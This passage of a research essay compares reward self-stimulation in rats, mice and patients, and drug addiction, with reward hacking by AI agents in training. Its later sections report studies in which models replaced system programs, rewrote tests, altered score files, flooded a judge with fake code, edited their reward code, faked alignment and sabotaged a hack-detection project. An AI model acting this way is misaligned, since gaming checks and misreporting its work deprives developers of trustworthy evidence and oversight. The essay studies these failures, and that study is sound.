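People can activate the midbrain to some extent by imagining rewards, and some get better at it with a feedback display. MacInnes's experiment found an average gain that lasted after the feedback ended. Sulzer's experiment did not, nor did the later one that Hellrung and colleagues combined with it. Mice learned to raise their cortical dopamine in two sessions, but stopped when doing so no longer earned them sugar. No experiment has yet shown that reward produced by thought alone can keep a behaviour going.

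To show this, researchers would need to see a new behaviour that nothing outside the brain had ever rewarded. A habit built with sugar or a smiley face wouldn't be enough, because it can last for a while after the reward stops.

One version of the experiment would start with people who can raise their midbrain signal without feedback. For each person, the researchers would find two scenes that the person imagines equally vividly and rates as equally pleasant, but only one of which reliably raises the signal. The person would then learn to imagine one scene after pressing the left button and the other after pressing the right, with no display, payment or praise. Neither the person nor the experimenter in the room would know which scene raised the signal. Later, the person could choose freely between the buttons over several hundred trials, and the researchers could use a PET scan to check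 whether the chosen scene released dopamine in the striatum.

If imagined reward works like the imagined meal, people might prefer the more activating scene at first, but the preference should fade as the scene loses its value. In the earlier example, the value fell by about nine-tenths after ten repetitions. A preference that lasted for hundreds of trials would mean that some people can reward themselves by thought. We would then need a reason other than lack of access to their reward circuitry for why they still make real meals.

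## What happened when drugs and electrodes opened a direct route

Electrodes and drugs act directly on the brain's reward signals, so they are natural tests of what a learner does once it can reach its own reward machinery. People opened these routes with tools and chemistry, rather than by acting on the circuit directly through thought. They often did so by accident, then passed the knowledge on.

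### Olds and Milner's rats

According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. In his own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the electrode had missed its target, and he first thought the rat was curious. He could soon lead it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with current. After 24 hours without food, the rat entered a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. It stopped halfway down the arm where it received current and never went on to the food.

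The first rat that could stimulate itself pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When Olds switched off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times, then went to sleep.

Olds and Milner (1954) compared electrode sites in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, they tested 15 rats with the current on for three hours a day and off for half an hour. The notes give the results for each site as the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once.

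| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the original paper's judgement that this reward's control over the animal was "extreme". The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, pressed the lever only when the current was off, so the current probably punished them.

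These percentages don't show how fast the rats pressed, because one press every 30 seconds would count as 100%. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates from later experiments. The pedal was below the box's only opening, so even without current a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour. After that, the rate fell to about five an hour or less. With current, the rate was about 200 an hour at some sites in the front of the forebrain, 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus and often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus. The highest rate, 7,000 an hour, came from part of the midbrain. At the best sites, rats learned to press within a minute or two.

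To test whether a small box might simply produce compulsive pressing, Olds put rats in a maze with the current at the far end. Their first run of each day, before they received any current, took more than 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days. They had remembered the current overnight and ran to get it. In another test, well-fed rats crossed a floor that shocked their feet to reach a stimulation lever. They endured far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would endure for food.

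Whether rats became satiated depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. The picture of a rat pressing until it collapses fits the hypothalamus much better than the septal area, where the original discovery was made.

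Rats that worked hard for the current did not always want as much of it as possible. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes two rats with two levers. Both levers delivered a pulse, but one raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. The rats switched between levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range for hours.

### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

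An electrode excites many kinds of cell near its tip, as well as fibres passing through. Drugs and lesions that interfere with dopamine also disrupt self-stimulation, according to *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, but those early methods could not single out particular cells. With optogenetics, researchers can use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then fire them with a laser through a thin optical fibre.

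In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a region next to the VTA. Eight mice had light-sensitive dopamine neurons, and four control mice had only a fluorescent marker. Pressing one of two levers set off five seconds of laser pulses. The eight mice learned to press that lever, but the controls did not, and none of the eight was hungry or thirsty. They pressed just as much during a second hour of stimulation immediately after the first, whereas an animal pressing for food slows down as it fills up.

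In other respects the mice showed restraint. When Rossi and colleagues raised the number of presses required for a stimulation from one to three and then five, the mice pressed more and obtained about as many stimulations as before. But they soon slowed down when each stimulation required five more presses than the last. When the laser stopped working, they stopped pressing almost at once, faster than animals usually do when pressing no longer brings food.

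In the most surprising test, four mice could keep the laser on for as long as they held the lever down. Over several days, they held it for shorter periods. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation was not an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, although it might have produced a delayed one. The result is tentative because there were so few mice, and holding a lever may be hard for a mouse to learn. Still, the mice did not act as if they were trying to get as much dopamine as possible, since they could have got more by holding the lever longer.

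### Mice that stopped and mice that continued

Pascoli and colleagues (2018) tested whether mice would endure foot shocks to get direct stimulation of the VTA, in an experiment described in Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). The mice first spent 40 minutes a day, over almost two weeks, avidly pressing a lever that activated their own dopamine neurons. The researchers then added a brief foot shock to a random third of the presses. About 40% of the mice then pressed far less, while 60% continued despite the shocks.

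The two groups had stimulated themselves about equally before the shocks began, so the amount of past reward does not explain the difference. In the mice that continued, the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps with decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to start voluntary actions, had become stronger. Weakening this connection made these mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening it in the mice that had stopped made them start again. Both changes lasted six days. Byrnes counts the cortex and striatum as part of the learner, so the mice had the same access to their reward machinery, but their learners used it differently. Nobody knows why the connection strengthened in some mice and not in others.

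*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same two groups in another experiment on VTA stimulation. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) then gave mice cocaine instead of laser light, and again only a fraction kept taking it when doing so risked a shock.

These experiments don't settle what goes wrong in compulsion. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts the dopamine experiments, in which the cortex seems to drive the behaviour more strongly, with other evidence from addicted people and animals that habit takes over as the prefrontal cortex loses control.

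### Patients with electrodes

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients at psychiatric institutions and gave some of them a button to stimulate themselves. One patient, known as B-19, was a young man with depression, suicidal thoughts and a history of drug abuse. Heath also used the electrode to try to change the man's sexual orientation, and arranged for him to have sex with a woman hired for the purpose. This was abuse regardless of what the experiment found, and patients in an institution could not easily refuse.

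B-19 pressed the button avidly, and Heath wrote that the stimulation gave him feelings of pleasure and warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, re-examined the reports and found no quotation in which B-19 himself called the stimulation pleasant. They suggest that it made him want to press the button again and to have sex, rather than replacing sex for him. Their reading is plausible, but a missing quotation is weak evidence about what a patient felt. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review, mentions other patients whose electrodes produced "extreme euphoria".

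In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues published a case that comes closer to reward tampering. Doctors treating a woman for chronic pain had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and given her a device to control the current. The current also produced erotic sensations. Eventually she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

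This case shows that a person can spend most of the day on self-stimulation while wishing to stop. It can't show how often this happens, because doctors write up the striking cases. It also doesn't show that reward circuitry was responsible, since relief from pain could also have kept the patient turning the dial.

Many patients react to electrodes differently. Berridge and Kringelbach describe depression patients who usually could not tell whether the stimulation of their nucleus accumbens was on. When doctors switched it on for one man, he noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. During stimulation, a woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years.

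### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach explain such cases by separating liking from "wanting", which usually occur together. Liking is the pleasure an outcome gives, and "wanting" is the pull that makes an animal pursue it, with or without a conscious wish. In their view, dopamine and most self-stimulation electrodes increase "wanting" but do little to increase liking.

Researchers measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as newborn babies do. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but they did not lick their lips more at a sweet taste, and sometimes gaped at it. Rats that had lost about 99% of the dopamine in these pathways still showed the normal signs of liking sugar.

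Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Drugs that disrupt dopamine reduce how much people say they want cocaine, but not how much they say they like it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take high doses of dopamine-like drugs begin to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

Cocaine nevertheless feels good to most people who take it. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the drug also releases the brain's own opioids, which do increase liking, or that people partly mistake strong wanting for pleasure. Both ideas need more testing.

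Given this distinction, avid pressing in self-stimulation experiments shows that something has reinforced the pressing, but not whether the animal enjoys the result. Byrnes roughly equates wanting reward with wanting to feel good. This may not hold when the route to reward is direct, since a learner could work hard for a signal it does not enjoy.

### How cocaine and opioids raise dopamine

A dopamine neuron normally ends its signal by reabsorbing the dopamine it has released, through a protein called the dopamine transporter. Cocaine blocks this transporter, so the dopamine stays outside the cell longer and keeps acting on neighbouring cells.

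Opioids such as heroin and morphine act at an earlier step than cocaine, which prolongs a dopamine signal that has already been sent. Other neurons inhibit the dopamine neurons of the VTA by releasing GABA. Opioids quiet these inhibitory neurons, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Opioids also act on many cells outside the dopamine system, including those that affect pain and pleasure.

*Heroin and its metabolites* reports that rats stimulate their own lateral hypothalamus more readily after heroin or morphine, and that morphine's effect did not fade over several weeks of intermittent doses. This suggests that the drugs and the electrode act on connected circuits. Drugs act more slowly and for longer than a laser, which can switch neurons on and off within a fraction of a second. Nature News reports that some of the researchers behind the 2018 experiment had earlier found almost identical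 changes in dopamine neurons and their immediate targets after cocaine and after laser stimulation.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 David Redish proposed a model of how such drugs could mislead a learner. He suggested that a drug, unlike food, adds dopamine of its own after the brain has compared the reward with the prediction. When the drug arrives, the error becomes

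δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the part of the error that the drug produces, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. δ never falls below D, however high the expectation V(s) rises.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. One cue comes before a natural reward of 1, and another comes before a drug with D = 0.5 and no natural reward. Nothing follows either outcome, so V(s′) is 0. The first natural reward produces an error of 1 and raises its cue's value from 0 to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19, and each later increase is smaller. The drug produces an error of 0.5 every time, so its cue gains 0.05 with every use.

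| Number of uses | Value of the natural cue | Value of the drug cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The drug starts as the weaker reward, but its learned value overtakes the natural reward's at the 17th use and has no upper limit. If D were an ordinary reward of 0.5, the learned value of its cue would settle at 0.5.

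Tampering with a score in agentic training does not have this effect. A forged pass changes the score before the trainer subtracts the group average, so its advantage disappears once every attempt at a task has a forged pass. To act like the drug in Redish's model, an attempt would have to change the result of the subtraction, which the trainer performs outside the workspace.

If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and Byrnes's "finders keepers" rule describes the same effect. Redish's model makes the testable prediction that blocking should fail with a drug. The error never disappears, so the added light should gain value too, at 0.05 per pairing in the example.

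Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking. Rats that had already learned one cue for the drug learned less about a second cue added to it, as they would have with food. This counts against the claim that cocaine always produces an error that learning cannot cancel.

Redish and two colleagues replied in 2008 by presenting the uncancellable error as one of ten ways decision-making can fail in addiction, so it need not occur with every drug or user. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) changed the model so that long use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. Their version stops the value from growing forever and predicts blocking with cocaine. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) found no blocking in the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine, so the original prediction may hold for some animals and drugs.

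The mechanism has better support than its application to cocaine. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) gave rats a new cue along with a sugar reward they already fully expected, and used a laser to activate dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. With this stimulation, the rats learned about the new cue. An artificial error can therefore teach an animal if it comes at the right moment, but cocaine may act too slowly to imitate one.

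Animals also stop faster than the model predicts. A cue worth 5.00 loses a tenth of its value each time the drug fails to come, so after seven such trials it is still worth about 2.4, more than twice the natural reward's maximum. Olds's first rat went to sleep after about seven presses without current, and Rossi's mice also stopped quickly. Animals apparently notice that a route has closed and stop before their stored values have had time to fall. They may start again as soon as it reopens, as both Olds's rat and Rossi's mice did.

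### How many users become dependent

If a direct route to the reward machinery were enough to capture a learner, most people who tried these drugs would become dependent on them. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate what share of people who had ever used a drug had become dependent on it by the time they were interviewed. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later American survey to estimate users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

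| Drug | Dependent by the interview (1994) | Dependent at some point in life (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

For most of these drugs, the majority of users never become dependent. Tobacco is the exception in the second column, although its immediate effect is much milder than that of heroin or cocaine. It is legal, cheap and easy to take many times a day, so users have far more chances to learn the habit.

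The figures reflect both how well people resist a drug and how easily they can get it. Price, law and fear of arrest limit how often people use cocaine, and household surveys tend to miss users who have died or are in prison. The surveys also predate the spread of illicit fentanyl, so the figure for heroin may be a poor guide to today's opioids.

Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin by pressing a lever, then offered them a second lever that opened a door to another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat over the drug, even when they met criteria for addiction modelled on those for people. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the social reward or punished the rats for choosing it.

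Olds's hungry rat chose brain stimulation over food, so an alternative reward does not always win. Food may compete less well than company does, or stimulation at a good site may be more rewarding than a dose of heroin. Offering rats a choice between company and stimulation of the hypothalamus would help to separate these explanations.

### What an open route means for the three views

Those who favour isolation correctly expected electrodes and drugs to have strong effects even in animals that had shown no sign of seeking such a route. Olds's rats stepped on a pedal a few times an hour when it was disconnected, and up to thousands of times an hour when it stimulated their brains. Lack of access to their reward machinery had protected them until the electrodes were implanted.

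But people got past the brain's insulation with drugs. They chewed coca leaves and smoked opium long before anyone knew about dopamine, and chemists later made purer drugs from the same plants. A barrier that holds against thought and ordinary action can fail once a species starts to experiment with its surroundings. This supports Everitt and colleagues' doubt that isolation will hold as learners become more capable, although people made most of these discoveries by trial and error, without planning to reach the reward circuitry.

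If the argument for removing incentives is right, a learner that understands the direct route to reward will take it and protect it. Portenoy's patient partly fits, since she altered the device to get more current. But she also asked others to take it away, which makes no sense for someone who wants only the reward. Most people know roughly what heroin does and never try it, just as Byrnes has never tried cocaine. Humans are evidently not pure reward maximisers, so we can learn little from their restraint about a learner that is one.

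Turner and Byrnes hold that a learner becomes drawn to a reward by experiencing it, and the sharp change after the first few pulses fits this well. But mice with similar histories of stimulation split into two groups, and in surveys, most people who have felt a drug's reward do not become dependent. A rewarded use makes another more likely, but how far this goes also depends on the individual and on which other rewards are available.

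Both of these protections are weaker in agentic training. If 17 in 100 cocaine users become dependent, their dependence doesn't change the brains of the other 83. But all 32 attempts at a coding task update the same weights, so one rewarded case of tampering changes the policy that makes every later attempt. The closest equivalent to the rats' option of opening a door to another rat is passing the task honestly, and honest passes are missing on the tasks where training reinforces tampering most.

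## Where agentic training leaves the reward, and what models do with it

Olds's rats needed an electrode to reach their reward machinery, and people needed drugs. A coding agent often has access from the start.

### Why the tests are within reach

To fix a bug, an agent has to read a project's code, change it and run it. Software projects usually keep their tests beside the code, so the agent's working copy tends to include them. It may also include the answer, because projects store a history of their changes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* cites a case in which agents found answers in their repository's history. The training recipe in *One to More, More to One* (2026) therefore deletes other branches, tags and leftover records before the agent starts.

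The verifier usually has to run what the agent wrote, because reading code rarely shows whether it works. In many command-line tasks, the agent's work is a change to the computer, such as an installed package or a running service, and the verifier inspects that computer using the programs on it. One task asked agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass without doing so: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right name, and replacing the program that lists the resolutions.

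Using one container for both work and scoring also saves computing resources. To score an attempt separately, *One to More, More to One* extracts the agent's changes, applies them in a fresh sandbox, adds the hidden tests and runs them. At 32 attempts per task, as in Ivison and colleagues' recipe, 1,000 tasks would need 32,000 extra sandboxes. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) also blame a growing market for such tasks, which pushes suppliers to ship quickly, often before anyone has tried to cheat the tests.

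An agent may therefore be able to reach the tests and their expected results; the libraries and system programs the tests call; the files, services and clocks they read; and the file or exit code that reports the score. Leftover solutions are often in the same place, although they are not part of the reward machinery.

### How many tasks can be cheated

Bercovich and colleagues gave 1,860 command-line tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. Two overlapping teams have published different counts of hackable tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* counts 409 tasks (the 22% mentioned earlier) with at least one hack that a judge model confirmed, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. Bercovich and colleagues put the candidate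 tasks through a second round of attacks and kept 331 (18%), only 14 of them from Terminal Bench 2.0.

Both papers report the same total of 3,632 hacks, so the difference probably lies in how they counted tasks, not in what the models did. For Terminal Bench 2.0, though, one count gives about a sixth of the tasks and the other more than half. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, version 2.1 has since revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks after users reviewed them.

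The table sorts the hacks by method, leaving out two small categories. One hack can count in several rows.

| What the model did | Hacks | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code that passes but has no real logic | 2,243 | Weak test |
| Made up the expected output | 1,071 | Weak test |
| Followed the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 | Weak test |
| Read the tests' source code or an answer key | 529 | Leaked answer |
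| Replaced system programs or libraries | 428 | Tampering |
| Used a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 | Weak test |
| Changed shared data that the tests rely on | 322 | Tampering |
| Added unused code to satisfy a text search | 312 | Weak test |
| Altered timers, counters or scores | 236 | Tampering |

The three tampering rows add up to 986, so by this classification between 12% and 27% of the hacks involved tampering. Most of the other hacks would still work if the tests were on another machine.

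In all of these hacks, the models had been told to cheat, and some followed that instruction more often than others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 48% of the tests it passed, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Hacking without a prompt

METR published an early count of unprompted hacking in June 2025, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there. Some of the hacks were tampering, including the replaced time function described earlier. METR asked o3 ten times whether a hack of this kind matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

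Later models still hack without being asked. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a flaw in the public test data. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could score well by looking up each user's earlier results instead of learning to predict. A hidden test with new users exposed the shortcut. Judge models classed 57.1% of all runs as hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

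Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the average from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more with the rule than without it. The agents could not edit the scoring program, so the study measures how often they exploited weak tests, not whether they would tamper with the scoring. It may also overstate how far the agents departed from their task, because the instructions told them to raise the public score.

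Other recent figures vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 models, while Atinafu and Cohen found that agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest model in any of these comparisons, cheated on 22% of Ghosh's impossible tasks. The rate depends heavily on the design of the task. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks, hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data made honest prediction easier.

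Researchers may also miss some hacks. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for hacks in records of agents' work, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the commands and their results.

### A model that overwhelmed its judge

There is less evidence from training itself. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that nobody had yet studied agentic verification in training. However, there are reports on particular training runs.

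*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a simulated smartphone in which an agent handles requests involving email, contacts, a calendar and other apps. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge checks free text. In search tasks, the only thing to check is the agent's final message to the user.

When the researchers used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its final message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them. In the published example, the agent writes that it will name the person the user has the most events with, then gives a long, convoluted series of conditional statements and no name. The researchers stopped the exploit in later runs by adding a check on the message's style. They don't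 report how often it happened.

This was a weak-test exploit, because the agent never altered the judge. Moving the judge to another machine would not have helped, because the agent influenced it through the message the agent was supposed to send. High accuracy on ordinary answers also gives limited protection. The published version of the verifier matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs by various models, but a model in training can learn to give the unusual answers that the judge still gets wrong.

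### Training with tests that the model can rewrite

Two controlled studies from 2026 let models tamper during training. Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* used number puzzles with a test program that the model could overwrite. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and stopped improving in real performance.

Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues also trained six models on another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two Qwen models began to hack within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. A similar proportion of models hacked without the worked solutions, but the damage was worse with them. A learner may therefore pick up tampering from examples, without discovering it during reinforcement learning.

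In the other study, *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), models solved LeetCode programming problems, earning 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the hacking condition, the models could also rewrite the tests.

In roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests but failed to earn reward that way. They turned to solving the problems honestly, then went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini was hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and could solve only 1.2% of problems on the first try. Wu and Tang suggest that the later hacks worked because the models had learned more about what a passing answer looks like from their honest attempts.

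Training discouraged tampering while attempts at it were failing, as the argument for isolation predicts. But tampering remained possible, so this protection was temporary. The hacking returned most readily when the models earned little reward from legitimate solutions, as we would expect from the earlier calculation with 32 attempts.

These are small models working on short problems. A model that spends hours on a large project has many more ways to tamper, but also more chances to partly succeed without tampering, so the rates may not apply to it.

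### Training with weak tests

In other controlled studies, the model cannot change the verifier but can learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts. The results depend less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the model can cause its errors on purpose. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards.

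Egashira and colleagues (2026) instead gave a verifier errors that a model could trigger. The verifier wrongly accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem that had a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the feature, multiplied by how much better it scored when it did. Both factors also appear in the earlier policy-gradient formula.

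*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) reports a similar failure with a verifier that nobody had sabotaged. The models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether their answer gave each example the right label. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. In training, the verifier's score began to diverge from the true score after about 250 steps.

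Models don't always exploit weak tests. Zhang (2026) trained a model on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong solutions. This raised the training score by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate tests essentially unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted solutions did not grow over 800 steps.

The most exact measurements come from Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They asked a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action, by naming the features of the case that determined the decision. They could compute the right features for all 124,416 possible cases, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One of their faulty verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize explanations that also named irrelevant features.

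After 150 steps with this verifier, the verifier gave the model a score of 0.940, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact verifier reached 0.871 on average. The hacked explanations were padded, in one case with eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Another faulty verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. Nearly every attempt received full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

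A developer who sees only the verifier's scores cannot tell honest progress from hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then

p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises the share of answers that are accepted from 0.60 to 0.70, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.54 to 0.49. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect this from the training record alone, because the same answers would have earned the same rewards if all the accepted ones had been correct. The developer needs outside information about which answers are correct, for example from auditing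 a sample.

### What reachable reward teaches beyond the task

A model that learns to exploit one test might cheat only on that test, or it might learn something broader. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by training a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to edit.

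Rewarding the model for lesser hacks did carry over to reward tampering, but rarely. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of these it also changed tests that could have exposed the edit. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000, given earlier, is closer to the count of seven. A model without the training sequence never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported much larger effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on documents describing them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be vulnerable. The hacks included ending the program before the tests could fail and changing how the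 test software reported results, both of which are tampering.

As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with earning reward. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

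The researchers then added a line to the prompt in some training runs, telling the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think a model that hacks against its instructions learns that it is the sort of system that does forbidden things, while one with permission has less reason to draw that conclusion.

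### How natural the settings are

The word "natural" in the study's title is open to dispute. The environments were real, but the researchers picked ones they knew a model could hack and told the model how. In an ordinary training run, a model would have to find the hacks itself and spend much of its time on tasks without them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows the same design with four smaller open models, and it too supplies the hacks through prompts or documents.

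Other work gives some reason to think this help matters. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to learn hacks through reinforcement learning, and six of Khalifa's eight models never learned them without worked examples. Denison's training sequence is even more artificial, because the researchers arranged the tasks to lead step by step towards tampering.

But ordinary training text may provide the same knowledge as the researchers' documents, as Turner's concession about language models implies. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* also cites an August 2026 statement from Anthropic for the claim that environments vulnerable to hacking contribute disproportionately to misalignment, which suggests that the problem extends beyond experiments. The strongest doubts are therefore about how large the effect is in ordinary training, more than whether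 it can occur there.

### Whether the models came to want reward

The inoculation result fits Turner's view that reward need not become a goal. The model earned reward for the same kinds of hack with and without the permissive line, yet it learned to behave very differently elsewhere. If training simply made reward the model's goal, one sentence about whether hacking was acceptable should have made less difference.

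The tampering studies partly fit Turner's view. Several models with access to the tests never learned to overwrite them, and even Denison's model almost never tampered with its reward. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate of 99.9% is above the 70% Turner required to change his mind, but he also required varied settings. Wu and Tang's models had earned reward for rewriting tests in the same kind of problem, so a narrow habit explains the result just as well as a desire for reward.

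His view offers little reassurance about models that have already hacked. Anthropic's model tried to sabotage work that brought it no reward in training, so it had learned something broader than a habit of editing tests, even if that was not a wish for reward. Redwood Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol hacks because doing so raises its score, which suggests that some models do pursue scores, at least within a task.

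An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a model to hack and then giving it three kinds of new tasks. In the first, hacking would make the tests pass and raise the score. In the second, it would make the tests pass without affecting the score, and this would be made clear to the model. In the third, it would do neither. A model that hacks to raise its score should do so only in the first kind, one that hacks to make tests pass should do so in the first two, and one with a general habit of hacking should do so in all three.

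Whichever explanation is right, permitting the model to hack is at best a partial remedy for a developer. It reduced the harm that spread to other tasks, but the model still hacked in almost every attempt, so its rewards gave almost no evidence of whether it could do the work.

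## Which separations reduce tampering, and by how much

Each separation closes only some of the learner's routes to the reward machinery, and some separations close far more than others. In one analysis of past hacks, running the verifier in its own environment would have closed most of the routes to the tests and the score, while cutting off internet access would have closed about 2%.

### One coding task, measure by measure

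Suppose that, in the earlier task of counting certain numbers between two limits, the model's function, the tests and the score file are all in one container. For the limits 10 and 20 and *k* = 3, the tests expect 2, and the model can't find a legitimate way to return that answer.

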